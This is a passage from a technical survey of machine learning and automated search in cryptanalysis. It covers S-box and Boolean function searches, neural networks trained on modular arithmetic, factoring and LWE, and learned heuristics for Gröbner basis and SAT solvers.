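Reinforcement learning has played a smaller part. The method in *On the Design of Chaos-Based S-boxes* (2020) comes close to it, treating each output bit as a slot machine and repeatedly trying changes to the bit with the lowest nonlinearity. It reached average nonlinearities of 112 to 114.5 across the eight individual output bits. These averages look better than the figure for AES, but they leave out the other 247 combinations of output bits, any of which an attacker could use.

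The table compares the results. Its last column is a rough estimate that treats the 65,025 Walsh values of a random 8-bit permutation as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 16.

| 8-bit S-box | Nonlinearity | Largest Walsh value | Estimated share of permutations this good |
|---|---|---|---|
| typical random permutation | 92–94 | 68–72 | common |
| simulated annealing (Clark and colleagues) | 102 | 52 | 1 in 10^21 |
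| genetic algorithm with tree search (Tesař) | 104 | 48 | 1 in 10^50 |
| AES | 112 | 32 | 1 in 10^965 |

The difference between a nonlinearity of 104 and one of 112 matters to an attacker. In the usual estimate, a linear attack on four rounds of AES passes through at least 25 S-boxes, and their correlations multiply. The largest correlation is 1/8 for the AES S-box, which has nonlinearity 112, and 3/16 for an S-box with nonlinearity 104. The number of messages needed is roughly the inverse square of the product, which is 2^150 for AES and 2^121 with the weaker S-box. Only 2^128 different message blocks exist, so the four-round attack is impossible against AES but only impractical with the weaker S-box.

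### Why algebra does better

By this estimate, search finds in tens of thousands of steps what random sampling would find once in 10^50 attempts. But the same estimate also suggests that no S-box as good as the one in AES should exist, since there are only about 10^507 permutations of 256 values.

Such a table exists because the Walsh values are not independent. For field inversion they are essentially Kloosterman sums, which number theorists have studied for a century, and a theorem bounds their absolute values by 32. A search has to reduce the values without that theorem. In a typical random permutation, around 2,200 values exceed that bound, and each swap of two entries changes 16,384 values by 4, some up and some down. Most swaps near a good table therefore make it worse.

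### Searching for formulas and subspaces

Searches do better when they look for a compact description of a function. *A Matter of Representation* (Carlet, Đurasević and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Stjepan Picek and others on functions of eight variables. Genetic programming, which evolves formulas, reliably found bent functions, whereas algorithms that evolved truth tables never did within the same budget. The bent function x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄ ⊕ x₅x₆ ⊕ x₇x₈ has a short formula that extends to any even number of variables, but its truth table has 256 entries. FunSearch similarly benefited from evolving programs instead of lists of points.

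Picek and Domagoj Jakobovic evolved rules for building larger bent functions from smaller ones. This worked for up to 20 variables, while a direct search with the same budget worked only up to 12. *NegaBent, No Regrets* (2026) says that evolving a bent function is no longer necessarily difficult and that the main problem is the computation needed to evaluate nonlinearity. At 20 variables, one evaluation takes about 21 million steps.

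However, the functions may not be very new. Carlet and colleagues computed an algebraic invariant of bent functions evolved by genetic programming, and every value fell within the range possible for the Maiorana–McFarland class, a well-known family that includes x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄.

To get different functions, Carlet and colleagues searched for partial spreads, which are families of subspaces that meet only at zero. For example, in four dimensions, {0000, 0001, 0010, 0011} and {0000, 0100, 1000, 1100} meet only at 0000, and the function that is 1 on their six nonzero members is bent. With ten variables, the construction needs 16 such subspaces, chosen from more than 100 million.

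The score counted the nonzero vectors that any two subspaces shared. The search always failed on ten variables when it described each subspace by a list of basis vectors. The researchers then fixed two of the subspaces and described the others by 5 × 5 matrices, using the fact that two of these subspaces share only the zero vector exactly when the difference of their matrices is invertible. They also added a step that removed a conflicting subspace and rebuilt it. Every run succeeded with both changes, but neither change was enough alone. The score was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference.

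Evolutionary search solved a harder version with 17 subspaces in 74% of runs. A simple greedy method using the same matrices did better on that version, but neither method solved the 12-variable problem within 24 hours.

### Nine variables: 241 and 242

Search has also outperformed algebraic methods. There are no bent functions of nine variables, but joining two eight-variable bent functions gives a nine-variable function with a nonlinearity of 240. The best upper bound is 244, and for years nobody knew whether 241 was possible. *A Systematic Study on the Design of Odd-Sized Highly Nonlinear Boolean Functions* (Carlet, Đurasevic and colleagues, 2025) reports early results of 236 for genetic algorithms, 238 for simulated annealing and 240 for custom heuristics.

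There are 2^512 Boolean functions of nine variables. In 2006 Selçuk Kavut, Subhamoy Maitra and Melek Diker Yücel searched only those whose output stays the same when the input bits rotate. For example, the input 000000001 must give the same output as 000000010 and the seven other rotations. This leaves 60 free bits in the truth table instead of 512, and they found a function with nonlinearity 241.

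A later search of all 2^60 functions found none better. Kavut and Yücel therefore relaxed the symmetry in *9-variable Boolean Functions with Nonlinearity 242 in the Generalized Rotation Class* (2008). They required the output to stay the same only when the input bits rotate by three places, which leaves 176 free bits, or 104 if the output must also stay the same when the input is reversed. They found functions with nonlinearity 242 in both classes. A typical run on the smaller class took 77 seconds on a Pentium 4 computer with 256 megabytes of memory.

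The choice of symmetry mattered more than computing power, and it had a precedent. In 1983 Patterson and Wiedemann found exceptionally nonlinear functions of 15 variables in a class closely related to the rotation-symmetric ones. But a search that required too much symmetry would have missed the 242 result, and Kavut and Yücel had no theorem for deciding in advance how much to require.

Evolutionary algorithms matched the 2006 result much later. Carlet and colleagues reached 241 with a genetic algorithm, but only after restricting it to rotation-symmetric functions and adding a local search. The same changes made genetic programming perform worse on average, perhaps because its formulas were poorly suited to describing the reduced table.

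### APN permutations

Differential uniformity cannot be lower than 2, because if changing x to x ⊕ a causes a certain output change, so does changing x ⊕ a back to x. Functions with a differential uniformity of 2, like the 3-bit S-box above, are called almost perfect nonlinear (APN). Many ciphers also need an S-box to be a permutation so that the receiver can undo it. APN permutations are plentiful for odd numbers of bits, but designers usually prefer 8-bit S-boxes.

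Researchers know of only one APN permutation on an even number of bits, and it is on six bits. Hou had conjectured that none existed, but John Dillon presented this one in 2009, according to *APN Permutations*, a page on a wiki about Boolean functions. Dillon and colleagues started from an APN function that was not a permutation and applied a transformation that preserves the APN property, rather than searching through permutations. In *Cryptanalysis of a Theorem*, Perrin, Udovenko and Biryukov (2016) later found a simple structure inside the permutation, which they called a butterfly.

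As of November 2026, it was not known whether APN permutations exist on eight bits or any larger even number of bits. Bellini (2026), *Testing CCZ-equivalence to permutations via projections of Walsh zero spaces*, used simulated annealing on eight bits to minimize a score that is zero exactly when a permutation is APN. Eighteen runs of 20 million moves each, starting from random permutations, ended with scores between 4,776 and 4,926. Field inversion, the core of the AES S-box, has a score of 255.

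Starting from field inversion did not help. Of the 32,640 possible swaps of two entries, 255 left the cost unchanged and all the others raised it by at least 222. Annealing runs of 20 million moves from the same starting point found nothing better.

Human ideas about structure can fail too. Bellini also tested 7,680 choices of parameters for eight-bit butterflies, the structure behind Dillon's example. The lowest cost was 8,280, worse than annealing achieved from random tables.

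The indirect route that worked for six bits has not worked for larger sizes either. Researchers have found about 3.8 million inequivalent quadratic APN functions on eight bits, and the transformation turns none of them into a permutation. For ten bits, *Quadratic APN Functions of F₂¹⁰ with a Self-Equivalence of Prime Order* (Bellini, 2026) divides the quadratic functions with a certain kind of symmetry into 299 types and settles 298 of them. These contain 29 classes of APN functions, four of them new, but again none that the transformation turns into a permutation. The question remains open for functions that lack this symmetry or are not quadratic.

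### Contributions from language models

The older searches could not draw on the mathematical literature to choose a symmetry or an encoding. A language model might be able to, which would reduce the need for human guidance. In the 2026 work on these functions, however, language models helped mainly with code and proofs. Bellini used Claude to help write the code and the first draft of the study of annealing and equivalence, but the search for an eight-bit APN permutation failed.

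In *Theoretical Open Problems in Symmetric Cryptography*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose intermediate statements and plan proofs, and kept only the steps that a proof assistant accepted. One result concerns balanced functions, which return 0 and 1 equally often. Genetic algorithms had found balanced functions of eight variables with nonlinearity 116, but nobody knew whether 118 was possible. Yuan and colleagues proved, with the help of an exact computer classification, that 118 is impossible, so the genetic algorithms had already reached the maximum.

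The theorem also limits S-boxes, because every combination of output bits from a permutation is balanced. No 8-bit permutation S-box can therefore have nonlinearity above 116, which leaves 114 and 116 as the only values that would improve on AES.

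## Neural networks trained on modular arithmetic, common divisors and factoring

Program search looks for one good object at a time. A more direct use of machine learning would be to train a neural network on millions of solved problems so that it learns the method. Examples are easy to make for factoring, because multiplying two primes gives a problem with a known answer. If a network learned to factor this way, nobody would have to invent an attack.

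A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the network's answers with the correct ones and computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error fastest. It then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Most of the experiments below use small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can often work out exactly what method these small networks have learned.

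### Modular addition and multiplication

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

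The network had learned to place numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, so that adding becomes rotating. At frequency k, the number *a* sits k*a*/113 of a turn around the circle. The network combines the positions of *a* and *b* using the usual formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(*a* + *b* − c)/113)

The correct answer scores 1, but with only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

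When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the others instead, accuracy improved slightly. The network had developed the circular method gradually while still relying on memorised answers, and accuracy jumped only when a penalty on large weights removed those answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings produce different circuits.

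So gradient training can find an algorithm that nobody supplied. But this network stored a separate entry for each of the 113 numbers and was trained on almost a third of all possible inputs, neither of which is possible for a 256-bit modulus.

Multiplying numbers modulo a prime adds their discrete logarithms. In the group modulo 23 used earlier, with base 5, 10 has logarithm 3, 2 has logarithm 2, and their product, 20, has logarithm 5. A network that learned a table of logarithms could therefore multiply by adding angles on a circle. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on multiplication have weights made mostly of cosines or mostly of sines. A table of logarithms would produce this pattern. Replacing x by −x shifts its logarithm by half a cycle, so a wave in the logarithm either stays the same,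 as a cosine of x does, or changes sign, as a sine of x does.

Such a table is harmless when the modulus has two or three digits, and even then it can be hard to learn. François Charton and Julia Kempe found that transformers usually failed to learn multiplication modulo 67 from a large set of examples, each shown only once, but reached 100% accuracy with a smaller set shown repeatedly.

### Greatest common divisors

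In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained transformers on pairs of numbers up to a million. With numbers written in base 10, the network gave the correct divisor for 84.7% of random pairs. That score overstates what the network learned, because 61% of random pairs have no common factor except 1. When Charton tested every divisor from 1 to 100 equally often, the network predicted only 13 of them correctly.

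The network outputs 2 for 12 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6. The final digits, 2 and 8, show that both numbers are even, but not whether they are divisible by 3. The network outputs 2 for essentially every pair whose greatest common divisor is 6. It also outputs 5 when the greatest common divisor is 15, and 10 when it is 30.

The base in which the numbers were written affected which divisors the network learned. It learned 38 in base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, but only 1 and 31 in base 31. The network's size made little difference. In base 30, a network with 714 million weights scored 93.4%, and one with fewer than 300,000 scored 93.3%.

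With much longer training, some networks also learned small primes that do not divide the base. One model in base 1000 showed no progress for 100 rounds of training, then learned to recognise 3 within about five more rounds. Changing the training examples helped more than training for longer. Charton included many more small numbers, so that easy cases such as 6 and 9 came up often, and the best network learned 73 divisors. Also showing the rarer divisors more often raised the total to 91, leaving out only the primes above 53.

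These networks learned something like a sieve, one prime at a time, and none of them found Euclid's algorithm. Euclid's algorithm repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller, until the remainder is zero. For 18 and 12 the steps are (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), and the same rule works for numbers of any length. Learning one prime at a time would be hopeless for factoring an RSA key, because its prime factors have about 300 digits and there are far too many primes of that size to learn individually.

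### Pseudo-random numbers and the Möbius function

A linear congruential generator produces numbers that look random by repeating a simple rule, x → ax + c modulo m. The rule 5x + 3 modulo 16, starting from 1, gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders modulo 4 cycle through 1, 0, 3, 2.

Transformers can learn to exploit such patterns. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many generators and tested them on new choices of *a* and *c*. The transformers succeeded for moduli up to 2^32 when the modulus was the same as in training, and up to 2^16 when it was also new. They had learned to factor the modulus and to predict the number digit by digit. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, proved that a transformer that writes out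 intermediate steps can simulate both these generators and the Mersenne Twister, a more elaborate one. Neither result threatens encryption, because cryptographers avoid these generators, whose outputs can be predicted with ordinary algebra from a modest number of earlier ones.

Computing the Möbius function of an integer n is closer to factoring. The function is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. No known method computes it significantly faster than by factoring n.

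Lowry-Duda (2025), in *Studying number theory with deep learning*, gave a transformer the remainders of numbers up to 10^13 on division by each of the first 100 primes. The network predicted the Möbius function correctly 50.98% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always guessing 0. On the simpler question of whether a number is squarefree (not divisible by a square larger than 1), it was correct 70.64% of the time, compared with 60.79% for always guessing yes.

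Lowry-Duda then trained another network on only the remainders for 2 and 3, and it still scored 70.1%. Parity explains this score. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree but only 41% of even ones are, so checking only whether n is even can give the right answer 70.3% of the time. None of the networks could distinguish +1 from −1, which depends on the number of prime factors. Being able to do so would not directly break RSA, because the product of two different primes always has the value +1.

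### Learning to factor

The most ambitious direct attempt is Google DeepMind's *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), in which a transformer receives the binary digits of n and fills in the digits of its two prime factors. The network predicts every digit, hides a random stretch of each factor, predicts the hidden digits again using the visible ones, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The test numbers did not appear in training, but their prime factors did, as factors of other numbers.

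| Length of each prime | Solved with 1,024 steps | Solved with 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|
| up to 15 bits | 64.55% | 87.60% |
| up to 20 bits | 1.86% | 8.30% |
| up to 34 bits | 0% | 0% |

Trial division would solve every problem in the first row with at most 16,384 divisions, and each division takes far less computation than one step of a network with 325 million weights.

The paper's abstract reports factoring 68-bit integers, up from a previous record of 56 bits for learned methods, but this rests on a single success. Don Coppersmith showed in the 1990s how to use the lattice algorithm LLL to recover a prime factor from the leading half of its digits. The network, which has 12 billion weights, therefore needed to get only the first 18 of a factor's 34 bits right. It did so for one of 15,523 numbers. Guessing a plausible first factor at random and dividing the number by it to get the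 second would have produced 0.62 successes on average, so the result is consistent with luck, as O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge. Pollard's rho factoring method needs only around 2^17 steps for a number of this size.

For primes of 15 to 18 bits, each extra bit roughly doubled the training needed to reach the same error. The running time of trial division grows at the same rate, and O'Donoghue and colleagues call the network's method a kind of learned brute force. If the trend continued, moving from 15-bit primes to the 1,024-bit primes of a typical RSA key would multiply the training by about 2^1,009. Three doublings are little evidence for extrapolating that far, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the network was finding anything like a sieve.

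Breaking factoring into smaller steps does not avoid the problem. *Searching for Primes* (2026) describes a game whose winning positions reveal the factors of a number, and a network trained to imitate correct play one move at a time. The network never completed a full solution, because choosing the correct next move amounts to knowing the factors.

### Transformers against learning with errors

Neural networks have had more success against LWE, but only for secrets in which most of the unknowns are 0 and the others are usually 1. Some designers want to use such sparse secrets because they speed up homomorphic encryption.

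*SALSA* (2022) introduced the method. Each LWE equation has the form **a**·s ≈ b modulo q, where **a** is a list of coefficients and s is the secret. A transformer learns to predict b from **a**. If its predictions are even roughly right, its weights must contain information about the secret, and the attacker can recover the secret by changing one coefficient of **a** at a time.

Suppose q = 100, the secret is (1, 0, 1) and the coefficients are (37, 81, 52). The exact value is 37 + 52 = 89. Adding 50 to the first coefficient changes the value to 39, but adding 50 to the second leaves it at 89. The attacker makes the same changes to the network's input. The matching entry of the secret is 1 if the prediction moves by about q/2 and 0 if it hardly moves. Averaging over many lists of coefficients makes up for poor predictions.

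The first version handled up to 128 unknowns, of which only three or four were 1. An exhaustive search could have found the same secrets, and the attack needed millions of equations, more than an eavesdropper could expect to collect. Its successor, SALSA PICANTE (2023), needed only four equations per unknown. It combined random subsets of them to make millions more, using BKZ to keep the coefficients small. VERDE refined this step and extended the attack to secrets that also contain −1. FRESCA reached 1,024 unknowns, partly by representing each coefficient as a point on a circle, the representation that Nanda and colleagues' network had learned in training.

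| Attack | Unknowns | Length of q | Ones in the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALSA, 2022 | 128 | 9 bits | 3–4 |
| PICANTE, 2023 | 350 | 32 bits | 60 |
| VERDE, 2023 | 512 | 41 bits | 63 |
| Alfarano and colleagues, 2026 | 512 | 41 bits | 70 (75 on synthetic data) |

The last three rows are less alarming than they look because they use a larger q, which makes LWE easier by making the errors smaller in comparison. NIST's standard ML-KEM uses a q of only 12 bits. With a q of that size and 256 unknowns, the record is 14 ones.

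BKZ also fails to shrink the coefficients of some unknowns, which researchers call "cruel"; the unknowns whose coefficients it does shrink are called "cool". For several years, networks recovered only secrets with at most three ones in cruel positions. With more than three, the sum of the large coefficients often wraps around q, and the network can't learn to predict the result.

Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, got past this limit and recovered secrets with up to eight 1s in the cruel part. They used up to 400 million training examples and, following Charton and Kempe, showed the model many of them repeatedly. They also improved recovery of the cool part once the cruel part is known, by repeatedly picking the cool unknown that seemed to contribute least and setting it to 0, rather than estimating all the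 cool unknowns at once. For secrets with 512 unknowns, 63 of them equal to 1, they estimated that the attack would recover 91%, compared with 15% for VERDE.

This is real progress, but preparing the data took about 42 million CPU-hours, or 4,800 CPU-years, more than factoring RSA-250 took. The result with 75 ones used artificial coefficients that imitate the output of BKZ, although tests on smaller samples suggest this makes little difference. Networks with more weights did no better.

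The search that the network replaces is also smaller than it appears. With 256 unknowns and a 20-bit q, only 34 positions are cruel, and there are about 18 million ways to place eight ones among them. The attack tries 15,000 guesses after each of up to 800 rounds of training, or as many as 12 million in total, though many are probably repeats.

*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compared an earlier version of the attack with three methods that use no neural network. Cool & Cruel prepares the data the same way, then tries every possibility for the cruel part. The meet-in-the-middle attack stores partial guesses and looks for matches between them. It shows that the equations are not random but does not recover the secret. The third is a standard lattice attack, which turns the secret into the shortest vector of a lattice. The table gives the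 largest number of nonzero entries each could handle.

| Parameters | Neural network | Cool & Cruel | Meet-in-the-middle | Shortest vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, 12-bit q | 9 | 11 | 4 | none |
| Kyber, 28-bit q | 18 | 25 | 12 | none |
| Homomorphic, 26-bit q | 10 | 11 | 9 | none |
| Homomorphic, 50-bit q | 17 | 20 | 16 | none |

Cool & Cruel did best throughout and needed far fewer processors. On the first row, it used 161 CPUs to prepare its data, while the neural attack used 3,216. The shortest-vector attack recovered nothing in over 1,100 hours.

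Kyber became ML-KEM, and the 12-bit parameters are those of its smallest version, which has 512 unknowns. These attacks recovered secrets with 9 or 11 nonzero entries, whereas a real Kyber secret has about 350 on average. By 2026, Alfarano and colleagues had outperformed Cool & Cruel on ordinary LWE in some settings. With 256 unknowns and a 12-bit q, their attack recovered secrets with 14 ones, compared with 12 for Cool & Cruel. They did not test the new attack on Kyber.

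### Parities and statistical queries

There is a mathematical reason why these secrets have to be sparse. It is easiest to see with parities. Someone secretly picks some of n input bits, and the label of each example is the XOR of those bits, written as +1 or −1. A network f has to learn the labels h(x) from random examples. If training minimises the squared error, the average gradient is

2·E[(f(x) − h(x)) ∇f(x)]

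Here E means the average over all inputs, and ∇f(x) describes how the output changes with each weight. The secret affects the gradient only through E[h(x)∇f(x)], the correlation between the labels h(x) and the components of ∇f(x), which do not depend on the secret. By Parseval's theorem, the squared correlations of any one function with all 2^n parities add up to the average of that function's square. If that average is 1, the average squared correlation is 2^(−n). For a 100-bit secret, a typical correlation is about 2^(−50), so the gradient is almost the same whichever bits the secret contains, and detecting the correlation takes around 2^100 examples.

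Yet parities are easy to learn by other means. Each example is a linear equation in the hidden bits, and Gaussian elimination can solve for them in a fraction of a second from slightly more than 100 examples. It combines individual equations, whereas the gradient averages over them and loses the information about the hidden bits.

Statistical-query algorithms receive only approximate averages over the data, and similar bounds apply to all of them. LWE is a version of the parity problem with a larger modulus and with errors, which also make simple elimination fail. When the coefficients are uniformly random, the waves cos(2π **a**·s/q) for different secrets are uncorrelated, except that s and −s give the same wave. Learning from gradients is therefore hard for the same reason as in the parity problem.

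Sparse secrets are an exception because there are fewer of them. Three ones can be placed among 128 unknowns in only 341,376 ways, so by the same argument correlations can reach about 1 in 600, which a network can detect. BKZ also helps because it makes the coefficients small, so they are no longer uniformly random and the correlations can be larger.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proved a bound of this kind for the function Lowry-Duda studied. As the numbers get longer, noisy gradient descent cannot beat a trivial guess by a useful margin unless its resources grow faster than any polynomial in the numbers' length. The theorem applies to networks that treat rotations of the input alike, with the numbers written in certain standard ways. Pozdnyakov notes that ordinary transformers need not satisfy these assumptions, but he expects transformers to fail too.

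Gradient training can fail on easy problems, so these theorems are not evidence that the underlying problems are hard. *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (2023) proves that the gradient contains negligible information about whether a discrete logarithm is odd or even, in any group with a prime number of elements. It presents this as provable security against gradient-based attacks. But the theorem also applies to addition modulo a prime, where finding a discrete logarithm is a division. For example, the discrete logarithm of 4 to base 5 modulo 23 is 10, because 10 × 5 = 50, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 23. Gradient training fails on this problem too, although a computer can solve it instantly with Euclid's algorithm.

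A reasoning model can write a program for Gaussian elimination or Euclid's algorithm because it has read about them, and it can also try to derive new methods. It does not have to discover a method by adjusting its weights on solved examples, just as people did not find the number field sieve by studying lists of factored numbers. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that predicting the digits of the factors directly poses no threat to RSA, now or in the future. Their evidence supports this for networks trained as theirs was, but Claude found its attack on HAWK by reasoning about the scheme, without training on solved HAWK keys.

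## Learned heuristics in Gröbner basis and SAT solvers

A neural network that can't predict a key might still help a conventional program find it. Some algorithms reach the right answer whatever choices they make, but bad choices can make them thousands of times slower. If a network makes those choices, its mistakes only waste time. Gröbner basis algorithms and SAT solvers are both of this type, and they matter to cryptanalysts because in principle they can solve almost any cipher written as equations or as logic.

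### Ciphers as equations

In an algebraic attack, the attacker writes a cipher as a system of equations and solves them for the key. Suppose a toy cipher adds the key bits k₁ and k₂ to the message bits 0 and 1, modulo 2, and outputs the product of the two sums. An attacker who sees the output 1 knows that k₁(k₂ + 1) = 1, so k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. For a real cipher, the attacker writes thousands of equations, with extra unknowns for the bits between rounds to keep each equation short.

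A SAT solver works with clauses instead. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true. The equation c = ab, for example, becomes three clauses: (a or not c), (b or not c) and (c or not a or not b).

A cipher's equations are easier to write down than to solve. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk described AES-128 with 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknown bits, and proposed a method that they thought might solve them faster than trying every key. Carlos Cid and Gaëtan Leurent later showed that the method was not an efficient way to solve the AES equations.

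### Buchberger's algorithm

Bruno Buchberger's algorithm of 1965 extends elimination from linear equations to polynomials. Peifer, Stillman and Halpern-Leistner (2020), in *Learning selection strategies in Buchberger's algorithm*, use this system as an example:

- x³ + y² = 0
- x²y − 1 = 0

The algorithm ranks terms, here by total degree, so the leading terms are x³ and x²y. It multiplies the first polynomial by y and the second by x, so that both begin with x³y, and subtracts:

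y(x³ + y²) − x(x²y − 1) = y³ + x

Next the algorithm tries to reduce the result by subtracting multiples of polynomials already on the list. Neither x³ nor x²y divides y³, so it adds y³ + x to the list and pairs it with each of the other two polynomials. Both new pairs reduce to zero, so the algorithm stops, and the final list is a Gröbner basis. Setting y³ + x to zero gives x = −y³, and substituting that into x²y = 1 gives y⁷ = 1, an equation in one unknown.

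A larger system can produce thousands of pairs, and every pair that does not reduce to zero creates more. The order in which the algorithm processes them can change the amount of work by orders of magnitude. Standard rules pick the pair whose leading terms have the smallest least common multiple, measured by degree or by the ranking of terms.

### Learning which pair to reduce

Peifer and colleagues trained a small neural network to pick which pair of polynomials Buchberger's algorithm processes next, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for every polynomial addition. They used only polynomials with two terms, because the algorithm never turns these into longer ones. On random systems with three variables and degrees up to 20, the network needed 22–37% fewer additions than the best standard rule.

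When roughly one polynomial in ten had an extra term added, the network averaged about 4,170 additions, compared with 872 for the standard rule, although it still did better on the median problem. Part of its strategy was a simple rule: pick the pair whose difference has the lowest degree after the leading terms cancel. That rule alone saved 12% on the original problems and averaged 625 additions on the problems with longer polynomials.

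In *Feature Engineered Reinforcement Learning for S-pair Selection in Buchberger's Algorithm*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) made the method work for polynomials of any length by describing each one with 17 statistics, such as its degree and number of terms. Their network did 25–53% less work than the degree rule on four of five sets of random systems with three or four variables. But computing the statistics takes time, and the network ran faster than the best standard rule on only two sets. On the better of these, it solved 2,000 systems in 61 seconds instead of 97.

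Another choice is how to rank the terms. Bunch, Ergür and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations*, trained a network to choose a ranking for a whole family of systems. By their estimate, the network's ranking needed about 70% less computation than the usual one on a problem from biology. On a problem from computer vision, the two rankings tied in most cases, and when the network's ranking did better, it saved less than 1%.

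None of these test systems came from a cipher. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that researchers have no shared benchmark for Gröbner bases and mostly train and test on random systems from the same generator. Most of the work also speeds up Buchberger's original algorithm, although its successors F4 and F5 are generally faster.

### Predicting a basis

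A network can also be trained to output the whole basis. In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a million examples for each type of system. Solving that many systems would have taken too long, so they started from random bases and scrambled each one into a harder-looking system with the same solutions. With two to five variables, the networks got 87–94% of bases exactly right when the coefficients were fractions, but only 29–51% when the arithmetic was modular (modulo 31), as it is in cryptographic systems.

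These predictions are not guaranteed to be correct, and confirming that a basis belongs to the original system can take as long as computing it. This matters less for an attacker, who can work out a key from the predicted basis and test it.

*HATSolver* (Malhou, Perret and Lauter, 2025) extended the method to 13 variables modulo 7 with a network whose structure follows the nesting of terms within polynomials. The network got 47–61% of bases exactly right, while two standard programs finished 5–34% of the systems within two hours. The comparison favors the network because it had trained on systems scrambled in the same way as the test systems, whereas the standard programs use no information about where a system came from. The systems are also small by cryptographic standards, since their unknowns have about 97 billion possible combinations of values, few enough for a computer to try them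 all.

In *Computational Algebra with Attention*, Kera, Pelleriti and colleagues (2025) used a transformer to help compute border bases while keeping the guarantee of a correct answer. Border bases are relatives of Gröbner bases for systems with finitely many solutions. The standard algorithm repeatedly multiplies every polynomial by every variable, then discards the products that add nothing new. Most products add nothing, so the transformer picks which ones to compute. The program calls the transformer at most five times before returning to the standard procedure, so wrong predictions cannot make the final answer incorrect.

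With five variables modulo 31, the transformer cut the average time from 7.60 seconds to 2.58. The researchers also wrote a faster elimination routine that involves no learning, and it cut the time to 0.88 seconds by itself. Using both cut it to 0.60. The routine alone therefore gave an 8.6-fold speed-up, and adding the transformer gave a further factor of 1.5.

### Branching and splitting in SAT solvers

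A SAT solver alternates between guessing and deducing. Suppose a problem has the clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (c or not a) and (d or not c). If the solver guesses that a is false, the first clause forces b to be true and the second forces it to be false. So a must be true, which forces c and then d to be true without another guess. Guessing first that d is true would not have determined any other variable. Modern solvers record a new clause after each contradiction and usually guess variables that have appeared in recent contradictions.

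In 2019 Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT, a neural network that takes a graph of a formula's variables and clauses and predicts whether the formula has a solution. Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner then used a similar network, NeuroCore, to guide a conventional solver towards variables likely to matter in a proof that no solution exists.

A neural network takes far longer to choose a variable than a standard rule does, so consulting it at every guess can cancel the benefit of better choices. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) run their network only once, before the search begins. The network gives each variable a weight, which the solver multiplies by its own score for that variable whenever it has to guess. This more than doubled the solver's speed in some cases and also helped on problems larger than those used in training.

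In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected better training data by pausing a solver, trying several guesses from the same point and comparing how much work each led to. A network trained on this data reduced the search on three families of synthetic formulas and improved running-time scores on competition benchmarks.

To solve very hard SAT problems, people fix a few variables in every possible way and give the resulting subproblems to different processors. Cryptanalysts do the same when they guess part of a key. A poor choice of variables leaves subproblems almost as hard as the original. *AlphaMapleSAT* (2024) describes a program that chooses the variables using a tree search, as AlphaTensor did for matrix multiplication. Its reward, however, comes from a solver and measures how much each choice lets the solver deduce. The tests used problems from combinatorics and quantum theory,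 not ciphers.

### Solvers rewritten by language models

Language models can also change the solver's code. In early 2024 they could not write a competitive solver from scratch. *AutoSAT* (2024) reports that they produced programs of under 1,000 tokens (word fragments), while even a very simple modern solver needs more than 5,000. They were better at editing existing code. In *SolSearch* (2025), Sheng and Huang used a language model to improve the running-time score of Z3, a widely used solver, by 11%.

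*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which Claude models revise whole SAT solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. SATLUTION started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one agent planned changes, another made them, and a cluster of computers timed the new version on that competition's formulas. Automatic checks caught 11 versions that crashed on some formulas and four that failed validation.

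After 70 cycles, the researchers tested the solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which had not been used during the search. The best one solved 347, about 4% more than the winning human entry, which solved 334 on the same machines. The second-best human entry solved 331. Solvers suit program search well because running time gives a graded score and a computer can check the answers. However, the benchmarks come from many fields, so this modest improvement is weak evidence about speed on ciphers.

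### Collisions in shortened SHA-256

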